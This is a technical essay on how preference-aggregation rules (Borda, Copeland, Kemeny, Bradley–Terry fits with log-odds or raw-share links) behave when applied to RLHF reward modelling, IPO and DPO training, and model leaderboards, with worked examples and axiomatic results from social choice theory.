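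The probit condition has the same form, and so does the condition for a least-squares fit with any increasing transform. Self-consistency is therefore an argument for fitting scores over averaging shares, but it doesn't determine which link to use. Chebotarev and Shamis state their theorem for complete tables, where average win rates also satisfy the axiom. The methods differ on this axiom only when the table has gaps. For tournaments in general, *Paired comparisons analysis* tests several ranking methods against a list of axioms and finds that the Bradley–Terry likelihood fit and a less familiar method, generalised row sum, are among the best performers.

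Taking account of opponents can make the order of two items depend on comparisons that involve neither. In the example, x leads y because s beat w, and y would lead if w had beaten s by the same margin. One might reasonably want to rule out such dependence. This condition is called independence of irrelevant matches, and it appears in some axiomatic arguments for the Borda ranking. Csato (2016) proves that no method can satisfy both this condition and self-consistency, so a leaderboard that gives credit for strong opposition has to give up the independence condition.

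## The case for raw shares: average win rates

A Bradley–Terry fit on balanced data ranks responses by average win rate even when its model is false. We can also argue for average win rates without any model of how people choose. In the example of four responses, c has an average win rate of 0.66, which means that a randomly chosen person has a 66 per cent chance of preferring c to a randomly chosen one of the other three responses. This figure doesn't depend on a noise distribution, and every person has the same influence on it.

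Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret the Borda score as an average percentile. It replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of responses that person likes less, then averages over people. Percentiles flatten extreme utilities, which is why the Pell Grant information lost in their example. The flattening is sometimes welcome, because they warn that giving full weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, so choosing raw shares over log-odds doesn't sacrifice a reliable estimate of average utility.

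### Young's theorem

The best-known argument for the Borda score is a theorem Young published in 1974, which Bubboloni and Gori (2022) restate and extend in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*. Young considered rules that take the rankings of any finite group of people and return one or more winners. He proved that the Borda rule, which picks the alternatives with the highest average win rate, is the only such rule that satisfies four axioms. *Neutrality* requires that the names of the alternatives not affect the outcome. *Faithfulness* requires that in a group of one, that person's favourite wins. *Cancellation* requires that all alternatives tie whenever every pair splits the group evenly. The fourth axiom is reinforcement in a form that allows for ties, which requires that if two separate groups have some winners in common, the merged group's winners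 are exactly those.

Bubboloni and Gori show that dropping faithfulness admits only two rules besides the Borda rule: the reversed Borda rule and the rule that always declares a tie. Cancellation is also a weak requirement, at least for the methods discussed here. If a method uses only comparison counts and every pair splits evenly, the data are the same for all alternatives, so neutrality already forces a tie. Most of the disagreement is therefore about reinforcement.

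It is easy to see why the Borda rule satisfies reinforcement. Suppose group 1 makes up a fraction λ of the merged population. Each merged share is λP₁(a,b) + (1 − λ)P₂(a,b), and averaging over opponents gives

B(a) = λB₁(a) + (1 − λ)B₂(a).

An alternative with the highest score in both groups must have the highest score in the merged group. This argument fails if we apply a curved transform to the merged shares, because Ψ(λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂) generally differs from λΨ(P₁) + (1 − λ)Ψ(P₂). The following example uses log-odds and two groups of a hundred people each.

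| | P(a,b) | P(a,c) | P(b,c) | a's log-odds total | b's log-odds total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| group 1 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.90 | **4.19** | 2.60 |
| group 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 | **0.45** | 0.41 |
| merged | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.19 | **1.30** |

Each group alone would choose a, but together they choose b. The shares satisfy the triangle inequality, so people with consistent rankings could produce them. In group 1, a's lead comes from the gap between 99 and 90 per cent, which is very large in log-odds. After merging, the gap is between 80 and 75 per cent, and most of the lead disappears. Raw shares favour b in group 1, a in group 2 and b in the merged group. Reinforcement doesn't apply to them here because the two groups disagree.

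Young's theorem shows that transforms other than log-odds also have this problem. Applying any finite, increasing transform that is odd about one half to the pooled shares, then averaging over opponents, gives a rule that satisfies neutrality, cancellation and faithfulness. If that rule ever chooses different winners from the Borda rule, it must violate reinforcement.

### What the proof uses

Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, prove a version that suits comparison data better. Their rule returns a ranking rather than a set of winners, and each person judges every pair. These judgments need not be transitive. They keep neutrality, cancellation and reinforcement (applied to each pair in the ranking) and replace faithfulness with a monotonicity axiom. Under this axiom, if a ranks at least as high as b, and one person then switches from preferring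 a third alternative c over a to preferring a over c, a must rank strictly above b.

The proof begins by adding to any group a mirror group whose members hold the opposite verdicts. By cancellation the combined group must be indifferent, so by reinforcement the mirror group's ranking must be the reverse of the original group's. The ranking can therefore depend only on the margins, the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. This means we can reassign verdicts among people, as long as the count for each pair stays the same. If a has at least as many wins as b overall, we can do this so that a has at least as many wins as b in every person's list. Rubinstein had proved the year before that, for a one-person group, the axioms imply a ranking by number of wins. So a ranks at least level with b for every person, and by reinforcement the same holds for the whole group.

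The reassignment step shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept that one person's preference for a over c completely offsets another's preference for c over a, whatever else either of them thinks. Nitzan and Rubinstein also check that each axiom is needed. For example, ranking alternatives by their number of majority victories, with Borda scores to break ties, satisfies every axiom except reinforcement.

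A related result by Denis Bouyssou, included in Chebotarev and Shamis's survey, starts from a table of numbers, so it bears directly on whether to transform them. It requires neutrality, monotonicity, and that the ranking stay the same when we add an equal amount to every comparison around a circuit. In the example of four responses, we can raise P(b,d), P(d,c) and P(c,b) by 0.9 percentage points each. Each of the three responses gains 0.9 points in one comparison and loses 0.9 in another, so the raw totals do not change. However, b's share against d rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and b's log-odds total rises from 4.11 to 6.38.

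These results assume that people have compared every pair equally often, or nearly so. Bubboloni and Gori's extension also covers uneven counts, but there the axioms select wins minus losses, which differs from the average win rate. When counts are uneven, merging datasets can reverse a ranking by win rate. Suppose one labelling team finds that x wins 9 of 10 comparisons against z and y wins 80 of 100, while another finds that x wins 30 of 100 and y wins 2 of 10. Both teams give x the higher win rate, but in the merged data x wins 39 of 110 and y wins 82 of 110. Wins minus losses avoids such reversals, but it rewards a good response for appearing often, which few people would want from a leaderboard.

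### Pooling before or after transforming

In the two-group example, we pooled people first and then transformed the shares. If we instead transform each person's own comparison probability pᵢ(a,b) and then average over people, the scores add up across people for any Ψ, and reinforcement holds for log-odds as well.

When each person simply picks one response, though, pᵢ is 0 or 1. A finite, odd transform turns these into −Ψ(1) and Ψ(1), and the average over people is

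Ψ(1) × (2P(a,b) − 1),

which is the raw share in different units. The transform has dropped out. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so we can't average them at all. Transforming first makes a real difference only when individuals supply probabilities, as a language model used as a judge can, or a person who answers the same question many times.

Two natural ways to pool such data are to take the mean of the probabilities or the mean of the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Aczél and Saaty (1983) characterised the geometric mean as a way of combining ratio judgements. One of their conditions is that inverting every individual ratio inverts the combined ratio. The arithmetic mean of ratios doesn't satisfy this, since the mean of 4 and 1 is 2.5, but the mean of 1/4 and 1 is 0.625 rather than 1/2.5, or 0.4.

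Averaging log-odds also preserves the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one person gives odds of 9 to 1 for a over b and for b over c, and hence 81 to 1 for a over c, while a second person is indifferent among all three. Averaging their log-odds gives odds of 3, 3 and 9 to 1, and the third is still the product of the first two, as the model requires. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.70, 0.70 and about 0.74, but the model would require the third to be about 0.84. So even when each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, their average shares can fail to fit one.

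A further property, *external Bayesianity*, requires that people get the same result whether they pool their probabilities before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose two people put the probability that a is better at 0.5 and 0.9, and both then learn something nine times as likely if a is better as if b is. Updating multiplies each person's odds by nine. Averaging log-odds gives odds of 27 to 1 in either order, while averaging probabilities gives 0.955 if they pool first and 0.944 if they update first.

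These are good reasons to average log-odds if the pᵢ are beliefs about a common fact. If they describe how often people would choose a, a developer wants the mean probability, because it is the proportion of choices that would go to a. The mean probability also limits any one person's influence. Suppose nine people prefer a to b with probability 0.6 and a tenth with probability 0.02. The mean probability is 0.54, but the mean of the log-odds is slightly negative, so the tenth person has reversed the result. If the tenth probability were 0, averaging log-odds would favor b for any values of the other nine below 1.

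Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study labellers who report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. They show that their rule for pooling these reports is equivalent to a family of rules for combining individual rewards that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. The equivalence assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among many options. Under this model, log pᵢ(a) − log pᵢ(b) = rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b), so for a plain average of rewards, averaging the logs averages the rewards. Because labellers may exaggerate to pull the result their way, Park and colleagues design a system of charges that makes honest reporting the best strategy. Labellers who only pick the better of two answers can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it, although they can still misreport which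 one they prefer.

### Training a policy on transformed shares

The choice of transform has a more visible effect when a developer trains a chatbot directly on it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the averaging objective described earlier, which they call *Ψ-preference optimisation*, or ΨPO. For a single prompt, with τ as the weight of the penalty, the policy π should maximise

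Σ_y π(y) g(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), where g(y) = E[Ψ(P(y,y′))] with y′ drawn from μ.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing the objective by τ and combining the two terms gives

−Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(g(y)/τ)) ].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) e^(g(y)/τ) over all y, and let π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(g(y)/τ) / Z. The expression then equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimum is

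π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).

Each response starts with its reference probability and gains or loses according to its average transformed share. (The name ΨPO has since acquired a second meaning. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use it for a family in which Ψ is a loss applied to the policy's own log-ratios, and not a transform of comparison probabilities.)

With two responses and uniform π_ref and μ, the difference in g between the better and the worse response is (Ψ(P) − Ψ(1 − P))/2, where P is the share that prefers the better one. This difference is log(P/(1 − P)) for log-odds and P − 1/2 for raw shares. The better response therefore has probability σ(log(P/(1 − P))/τ) under log-odds and σ((P − 1/2)/τ) under raw shares.

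| P | log-odds, τ = 1 | raw share, τ = 1 | raw share, τ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Some of the difference between the first two columns of results comes from their different scales. Near an even split, log-odds rise four times as fast as the share, so a penalty of 1 is effectively much heavier for raw shares. The last column corrects for this, and the difference that remains comes from the bounds on average win rates. These lie between 0 and 1, so training on them can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), whatever the data. Training on log-odds has no such limit, and at P = 1 the worse response gets probability zero for every τ.

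Azar and colleagues consider this the main defect of log-odds, because observed shares of 0 and 1 are common even when the true shares are moderate. If the true share is 0.8 and three people judge the pair, all three prefer the better response 51 per cent of the time. Usually only one labeller judges each pair, so the observed share is always 0 or 1. Azar and colleagues suggest that conventional RLHF suffers less because its reward model does not fit the data perfectly, which would require infinite scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that DPO users can still stop training early.

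### Identity preference optimisation

With raw shares, g(y) is the average win rate against μ, and Azar and colleagues derive a simple loss for it, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). Define

h(y,y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)),

which measures how far training has moved the policy towards y and away from y′. At the optimum, h(y,y′) = (B(y) − B(y′))/τ for every pair, where B is the average win rate. One could therefore minimise the squared gap between the two sides, but nobody observes B directly. The data contain only single verdicts, I(y,y′) = 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise.

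It turns out that one can use I(y,y′) in place of B(y) − B(y′). The two losses differ only by a constant, even though the two quantities have different averages for any given pair. This works because h is a difference s(y) − s(y′) and because μ supplies both responses independently. In either version, the part of the loss that involves both the policy and the verdicts reduces to the average of s(y)(2B(y) − 1). Each recorded comparison then counts twice, once with the winner written first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. Adding these and completing the square leaves

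(h(winner, loser) − 1/(2τ))².

In IPO, each verdict pulls the log-ratio towards a fixed distance from its reference value. If the votes on a pair are mixed, the pulls partly cancel, and the average target is (P − 1/2)/τ. IPO is therefore a least-squares fit with the raw-share link, and on a balanced table the fit reproduces the average win rates.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed margin may be too small to overcome the reference model's bias. With τ = 1 the target is 0.5, so if the reference model makes the worse answer more than 1.65 times as probable as the better one, a perfect IPO fit still leaves the worse answer ahead. Ratios of this size must be common, because the probability of a whole answer is a product over many words. Lowering τ widens the margin but also weakens the penalty on every other pair. *Preference as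 Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that the loss keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities near its reference value but does not do this for either probability, so both could fall together while some third response gains. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique when μ and π_ref cover the same responses, and show that if μ leaves one out, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

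Their experiments are small. In one, the policy chooses among three abstract responses, and the dataset has one comparison per pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. They trained DPO and IPO for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO put all its probability on a for every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when τ was large. At τ = 1, the IPO formula gives a, b and c about 45, 32 and 23 per cent. In another experiment, DPO drove one response's probability to zero at every τ, which they attribute to that response never having won. However, the dataset they print for this case compares only the other two responses. Neither loss would move the third response with that data, so the actual run presumably included a defeat for it.

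A last experiment uses four responses. The first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to each of the other two with probability 0.75, and the fourth beats every other response with probability 0.75. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first, which they attribute to the 0.99 share skewing the result. But the fourth response also leads on average log-odds, by 0.82 to 0.60, and it would lead in a Bradley–Terry fit to balanced data, which ranks responses by win rate (0.69 against 0.50). Neither formula explains DPO's choice, which may have come from the sampling or the optimiser. A share close enough to 1 can put the first response ahead on average log-odds, but in this table it would have to exceed 0.996.

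These runs confirm that log-odds are fragile when shares reach 0 or 1 and nothing else restrains the fit. They don't show whether IPO produces better chatbots, because none of them involved a language model.

### Win rate as the goal

Developers often evaluate a finished model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its answer to a rival's. Training on raw shares optimises the same quantity, apart from the penalty. In *Preference Learning Made Easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that only a form of win rate can evaluate a generative model in a way that respects both the preferences in the data and how common each answer is. They recommend that methods optimise win rate or come closer to doing so, and they class DPO as a method that does not optimise it. But they also find that in practice the difficulty of optimising win rate can outweigh its theoretical advantages.

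Their "form of win rate" includes versions that apply an increasing function to each comparison probability before averaging. That function is Ψ, and it can change which model is best, as log-odds do in the example of four responses, whereas an increasing function applied to the overall win rate cannot. So the argument supports judging a model by an average over its opponents, but it doesn't favour raw shares over log-odds. Preferring raw shares requires a further reason, such as reinforcement, the limit on how much a single lopsided pair can affect the score, or the wish for a score that is itself a frequency.

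### When the majority's favourite loses

A majoritarian will object that average win rates can reject a Condorcet winner, as they did with a in the example of four responses. This can happen even when the majority is large. Suppose a fraction q of people rank a first and c second, and the rest rank c first and a last. With m alternatives, a's average win rate is q and c's is 1 − q/(m − 1), so c scores higher whenever q is below (m − 1)/m. With ten alternatives, c can score higher than a response that 89 per cent of people rank first.

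A Condorcet winner's average win rate always exceeds one half, the average over all alternatives, because it gets more than half the votes in each comparison. If we repeatedly remove every alternative at or below the average and recalculate, the Condorcet winner therefore always survives. In the example, the first round removes d and the second removes b, leaving a to beat c by 52 to 48. This procedure, Nanson's rule, uses raw shares throughout and is Condorcet consistent.

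But Nanson's rule violates reinforcement, as does every rule that picks Condorcet winners and treats all people equally and all alternatives equally. Suppose two people have the ranking a, b, c and one has b, c, a, so that a is the Condorcet winner. Now suppose there is a second group of six people, two with each of the rankings b, a, c; a, c, b; and c, b, a. Rotating the names of the alternatives turns these rankings into one another, so the rule must declare a three-way tie. By reinforcement, a must then be the only winner in the merged group of nine. But five of the nine prefer b to a, and five prefer b to c, so b is the Condorcet winner and the rule must pick b.

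The average win rates of a and b are equal among the first three people and remain equal after the other six join. Supporters of Borda and majoritarians disagree about whether a perfectly balanced cycle should affect the outcome. Borda's supporters think the six people cancel out, while majoritarians object that the six reversed the majority between a and b, and that ignoring this reversal means ignoring votes. Both sides read the data correctly, and anyone who would rather give up reinforcement will find Young's theorem unpersuasive.

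### Opponents and near-duplicates

An average win rate also depends on the opponents. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO with opponents drawn from the reference model, so the score is a win rate against the model before fine-tuning. If that model often makes one kind of mistake, beating responses with that mistake raises the score a lot.

The example of four responses shows how this can change the winner. Response c leads b by 1.98 to 1.87, but b does better against d, by 0.99 to 0.90. If we add two near-copies of d, which people judge just as they judge d, b overtakes c by 3.85 to 3.78, even though nobody's preferences have changed. On a leaderboard, a company could try this deliberately by submitting several variants of a model that its main entry beats more often than its rival does.

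If one response does at least as well as another against every opponent, its average win rate is at least as high for any mix of opponents. When the Bradley–Terry model is true, any two responses can be ordered this way. When the model is false, the mix can change the ranking even if scores are based on log-odds. The copies of d would also make b the winner of a maximum likelihood fit to balanced data.

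Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) state the requirement as an axiom, under which adding near-duplicates should barely change the learned rewards. As *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* notes, they show that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can satisfy it, by giving a response less weight the more it resembles others in the dataset. For average win rates, we could give d and its two copies a weight of one third each as opponents, which restores the totals of 1.98 and 1.87, so c leads again.

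Weights of this kind depend on the responses and not on the people, so scores still add up across groups and satisfy reinforcement. They violate neutrality, because the weights depend on the responses' content. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. Two medical answers that differ in a single digit of a dosage would be near-duplicates by most measures of text similarity, but a doctor comparing them would strongly prefer one.

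## The case for majority verdicts: keeping only which side wins

Adding near-copies of d moved first place from c to b under average win rates, but a stays the Condorcet winner however many copies someone adds, because a majority prefers a to each of them. Majoritarians think this is right, since a's claim to first place depends only on how it does against each rival. They can also object that averaging gives weight to the size of a majority. Shares measure how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it, so the 52 people who prefer a to c may care more than the 99 who prefer b to d. If a developer picks any response other than a, most people would vote to replace it with a.

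The *step transform* keeps only the verdict by setting Ψ to 1 for a share above one half and 0 for a share below it. This discards the size of the majority, but anyone who wants to average transformed shares and always find the Condorcet winner has very little choice of transform.

### What averaging demands of a transform

Three responses are enough to rule out raw shares. Suppose a beats b and c with 51 per cent each, and c beats b with 90 per cent. Then a's shares add up to 1.02 and c's to 1.39, so c comes first even though a majority prefers a to either rival. Log-odds put c further ahead, with 2.16 to a's 0.08.

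The same construction works against almost any transform once there are enough responses. Let a beat all m − 1 others with share p, and let c lose to a but beat the remaining m − 2 with share q, where p and q are any two shares above one half. Suitable voters always exist. A fraction p of them put a first and the rest put a last. Independently of that, a fraction q put c at the top of what remains and the others put it at the bottom. For a to score higher than c we need

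(m − 1)Ψ(p) > Ψ(1 − p) + (m − 2)Ψ(q).

Dividing by m − 2 and letting m grow sends the Ψ(1 − p) term to zero, which leaves Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ(q). The same argument with p and q swapped gives Ψ(q) ≥ Ψ(p), so Ψ takes a single value H at every share above one half. Substituting H into the original inequality gives H > Ψ(1 − p), so Ψ is lower than H at every share below one half. These conditions are also sufficient if Ψ(1/2) ≤ H, because the Condorcet winner then scores (m − 1)H, while any rival gets at most (m − 2)H from its other comparisons and less than H from its loss to the winner.

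Condorcet consistency leaves Ψ free to vary below one half. For example, under Ψ(p) = min(p, 1/2), scores depend on the size of defeats but not of victories, and a Condorcet winner always comes first. Pairwise majority consistency removes this freedom. Suppose b comes just above c in the majority ranking, with many responses above both. Against each of those responses, b has share s and c has share t. However many there are, b must score higher than c, so Ψ(s) ≥ Ψ(t). Since s and t can be any two shares below one half, Ψ must be constant there too. This leaves only the step transform, apart from the choice of unit and the treatment of exact ties.

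A less abrupt transform will do if the number of responses is fixed and no majority is too narrow. If Ψ is increasing and odd about one half, and every majority is at least p, the Condorcet winner comes first whenever Ψ(p) is more than (m − 2)/m of Ψ(1). With ten responses this means four fifths, which p − 1/2 reaches only at 90 per cent. (A much weaker condition is enough when the transformed shares are payoffs in a game.)

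### The Copeland rule

Adding up verdicts gives the Copeland score. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) defines a family of such rules, in which each side of an even split earns α points, with α between 0 and 1. It notes that all of these rules are Condorcet consistent. Most authors take α = 1/2, which gives the same order as victories minus defeats. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) use the latter version in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*.

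The Copeland score also has a meaning when there is no Condorcet winner. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) shows that it equals m − 1 minus the smallest number of pairwise verdicts we would have to reverse to make the alternative a Condorcet winner. The Borda score can be read similarly, using the smallest number of swaps of adjacent alternatives that would put the alternative at the top of every ballot. Both rules therefore choose the alternative that needs the fewest changes, counted in verdicts for Copeland and in swaps for Borda.

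Adding a copy of a response can still change the Copeland ranking when majorities form a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each has 1 point. If we add a copy of b and people split evenly between the two, a has 2 points, b and its copy have 1.5 each, and c has 1.

For many datasets, verdicts and averages give the same ranking. Le Caillec and colleagues cite a result that the Borda and Copeland rankings agree under *strong stochastic transitivity*, the condition that if majorities prefer a to b and b to c, then the majority for a over c is at least as large as the larger of those two. Under this condition, every increasing transform gives the same ranking, because a response that beats another has at least as large a share against every third response. Data from a Bradley–Terry model always meet the condition. The example of four responses doesn't, because a beats c and c beats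 b with 60 per cent, so a would need at least 60 per cent against b but has only 52.

How often this happens depends on the data. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), which studies algorithms that learn by choosing what to compare next, found that the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51.49 per cent of the preference matrices it tested. It also argues that when a Condorcet winner exists, "there is good reason to insist on selecting it".

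### Majority labels in a Bradley–Terry fit

A developer who wants the Copeland order can keep the Bradley–Terry loss. The proof that a balanced fit ranks responses by average win rate doesn't require the table's entries to be shares. They can be any numbers w(a,b) between 0 and 1 with w(a,b) + w(b,a) = 1, and the fit ranks responses by the sum of w(a,b) over b. Xiao and colleagues prove this general version and apply it to a table of majority votes. Several people label each pair, and the developer replaces their labels with the majority answer, then trains as usual. Each w is now 0 or 1, so a response's sum is its Copeland score.

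This method, called *Copeland RLHF*, provably satisfies Condorcet consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality when every voter ranks all the responses. It also satisfies *majority consistency*, which requires that a response ranked first by more than half of the voters come first. Pareto optimality holds because, if everyone prefers a to b, anyone who prefers b to a third response also prefers a to that response. So a beats b and everything that b beats. Here the log-odds link gives the majority's ranking because the step has already reduced the data to majority verdicts.

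Xiao and colleagues observe that if only one person labels each pair, every w is 0 or 1, and standard reward modelling already satisfies both majority axioms. They formally assume that exactly one labeller judges every pair of responses to a prompt. Different people may judge different pairs, and one person's answers may form a cycle. Most datasets leave some pairs unjudged. The claim about a Condorcet winner still holds in that case, because such a winner must have been compared with every other response and won each time, but ranking the rest by number of wins requires every pair to be judged.

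### Scores without a maximum

The proof sets the derivatives of the loss to zero, and when there is a Condorcet winner this has no solution. With 0–1 labels, a response a that wins everything would need scores satisfying

m − 1 = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)),

but each of the m − 1 terms on the right is less than 1. The likelihood keeps improving as r(a) grows, and no finite score is best. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give the exact condition, due to Zermelo and to Ford. A unique best set of scores exists only if, however we split the items into two groups, some item in the first has beaten some item in the second. If the labels fit a single ranking, every split between the upper and the lower part of that ranking violates this condition, and all the gaps grow without bound.

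The theorem holds with the small penalty on squared scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues include in their loss. Capping the scores also guarantees a solution, but it can fail to preserve the order. Suppose the labels put twelve responses in a strict order and no score may exceed 1 in absolute value. The second response loses to the first, but its wins over the other ten raise its score to the cap too, so the two tie.

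Whichever repair a developer uses, the spacing of the scores reflects the penalty or the moment when training stopped. The majority-label table records majorities of 51 per cent and 99 per cent as the same 1. This is intended for a ranking, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores, which no longer measure how many people hold a preference.

### One person's answer as a majority

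When each pair has a single label, the "majority" in the theorem is whoever happened to label that pair. Suppose a different person, chosen at random, labels each pair in the example of four responses. The chance of winning all three labels is 0.52 cubed, or about 0.14, for a; 0.48 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 0.26, for c; and about 0.19 for b. Some response wins all its labels in about 59 per cent of such datasets, and the theorem guarantees that the fit puts it first. That response is a, the population's Condorcet winner, in fewer than a quarter of those cases.

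The expected number of labels a response wins is the sum of its shares, so single labels are a noisy sample of the Borda totals. When a network pools many similar prompts, much of the noise cancels, and the ranking by score moves closer to the ranking by average win rate.

Xiao and colleagues quote a different procedure that OpenAI has used, in which a labeller ranks four to nine responses to a prompt and every pair in the ranking becomes a comparison. All the labels for a prompt then come from one person, whose favourite wins. Response *a* wins 52 per cent of the time in the first electorate given for the example and 42 per cent of the time in the second, although both have exactly the same shares.

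*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports the theorem directly after the result that the fit follows the Borda count. The two are compatible because the Borda result is about the population's shares and the theorem is about the labels in one dataset. Xiao and colleagues, who proved the theorem, had shown earlier in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent as a function of human preferences, and using single labels doesn't change that. They offer their theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, but it can't explain much, because agreeing with one labeller per pair is not the same as agreeing with most people. They concede that the consistency is largely a by-product of the cost of labelling, and they recommend majority labels for anyone who can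 afford several labellers.

Majority labels match the population's verdict more often as labellers are added, but the improvement is slow when opinion is close. If 52 per cent of the population prefers one item, a single labeller picks it with probability 0.52, and a majority of three picks it with probability only 0.53. Reaching 95 per cent accuracy requires nine labels per pair when 75 per cent prefer the same item, about 65 when 60 per cent do, and about 1,700 when 52 per cent do.

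### Smooth versions of the step

Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and changes the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two smooth losses, named after the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule. The *Kemeny rule* picks the ranking that disagrees with as few of people's pairwise judgements as possible. It is Condorcet consistent because moving the Condorcet winner to the top from any lower position reverses only pairs in which most people prefer the winner, which reduces the number of disagreements.

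For a pair with score gap Δ = r(a) − r(b), their "soft Copeland" loss uses

s(Δ) = tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)],

an S-shaped curve that approaches a step as k grows. A label y, which is 1 if the labeller prefers a and −1 otherwise, contributes −y·s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ². Averaged over people, this is

−(2P(a,b) − 1)s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ².

Without the second term, the best gap would be infinite, because s keeps rising as the gap widens. An and colleagues prove that with this term, the best gap for a single pair is finite, favours the majority's choice, and grows without bound as λ goes to zero.

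This does not yet cover three or more responses, whose score gaps have to be consistent with one another. The paper's theorem on Copeland counting takes the scores as given and shows that the average of s over a's opponents approaches the share of responses that score below a minus the share that score above it. That holds for any scores without ties, so it doesn't determine which scores minimise the loss.

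We can work out what does. As the smoothing vanishes, s approaches 1 when a scores above b and −1 when it scores below. Leaving out the penalty, the total loss becomes

−Σ (2P(a,b) − 1) × sign(r(a) − r(b)), summed over pairs.

In the limit, the soft Copeland loss of a ranking falls by the margin of every majority the ranking agrees with and rises by the margin of every majority it contradicts. Minimising this loss is the same as minimising the number of disagreements with individual judgements, which is the Kemeny rule.

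The Copeland and Kemeny rules can differ sharply. Suppose 51 per cent of voters prefer response a to each of b, c and d, but 90 per cent prefer e to a. Each of b, c and d beats e with 55 per cent. Among themselves, b beats c and c beats d with 60 per cent, and d beats b with 51 per cent. These shares satisfy the triangle inequality, so a set of voters with these preferences can exist. Response a wins under the Copeland rule with three victories, while b, c and d have two each and e has one. The Kemeny ranking is b, c, d, e, a, which puts the Copeland winner last. It contradicts four majorities of 51 per cent, whereas any ranking that puts a above e contradicts a majority of 90 per cent. Average win rates would choose e.

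This happens because the loss acts on one label at a time. Averaging over people then uses P as a multiplier without first comparing it with one half. Transforming each person's verdict before pooling gave raw shares for the same reason. To count majority victories, a developer has to pool the votes on each pair before applying the step, as is done with majority labels.

At the other extreme, a heavy penalty keeps all the gaps small, so s is close to a straight line cΔ. Completing the square then turns the averaged loss into a least-squares fit of Δ to (c/λ)(2P(a,b) − 1). This is the raw-share link, which ranks by average win rate on balanced data. In the four-response example, a heavy penalty therefore puts response c, the Borda winner, first, while a light penalty with a sharp step puts response a, the Condorcet winner, first.

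An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine alternatives, each with its own free score. The soft Copeland loss usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, and the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner when the preferences came from a mix of groups with different utilities. These results fit the derivation, because the Kemeny and Copeland rules both choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, but only data without a Condorcet winner can distinguish the two rules.

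Sharpening the step also makes training harder. The soft Kemeny loss is σ(−yΔ/τ), and its slope has size σ(Δ/τ)(1 − σ(Δ/τ))/τ. With τ = 0.1, the slope is 2.5 for two responses with equal scores, but only about 0.0005 once the gap reaches 1. An and colleagues point out that training therefore barely changes pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide gap. The same is true of pairs it orders wrongly by a gap of 1, where the Bradley–Terry loss at the same τ has a slope of almost 10. A model that starts with a pair in the wrong order may therefore never correct it. No choice of smoothing can remove the difficulty altogether, because computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, as Le Caillec and colleagues note, and no known method stays fast as the number of alternatives grows.

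### Narrow majorities

The usual complaint about the step transform is that it treats 51 per cent the same as 99. In the example, the Copeland rule ignores the fact that 48 people in a hundred rank a last. A share measures how many people lose out, even if it doesn't measure how strongly they feel, and a rule that ignores this will sometimes choose a response that nearly half the population likes least.

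*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) measures how bad a voting rule's choice can be by its *distortion*, the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of the winner. It assumes that people's rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model, with a parameter β for how closely they track utility. The distortion of the Copeland rule is then at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) for any number of alternatives, which is about 5.1 when β is 5. Rules that rely mainly on first choices have no such guarantee, since their distortion grows with the number of alternatives or exponentially in β. A factor of five is still a large loss, but it is a worst-case bound, and typical losses may be much smaller.

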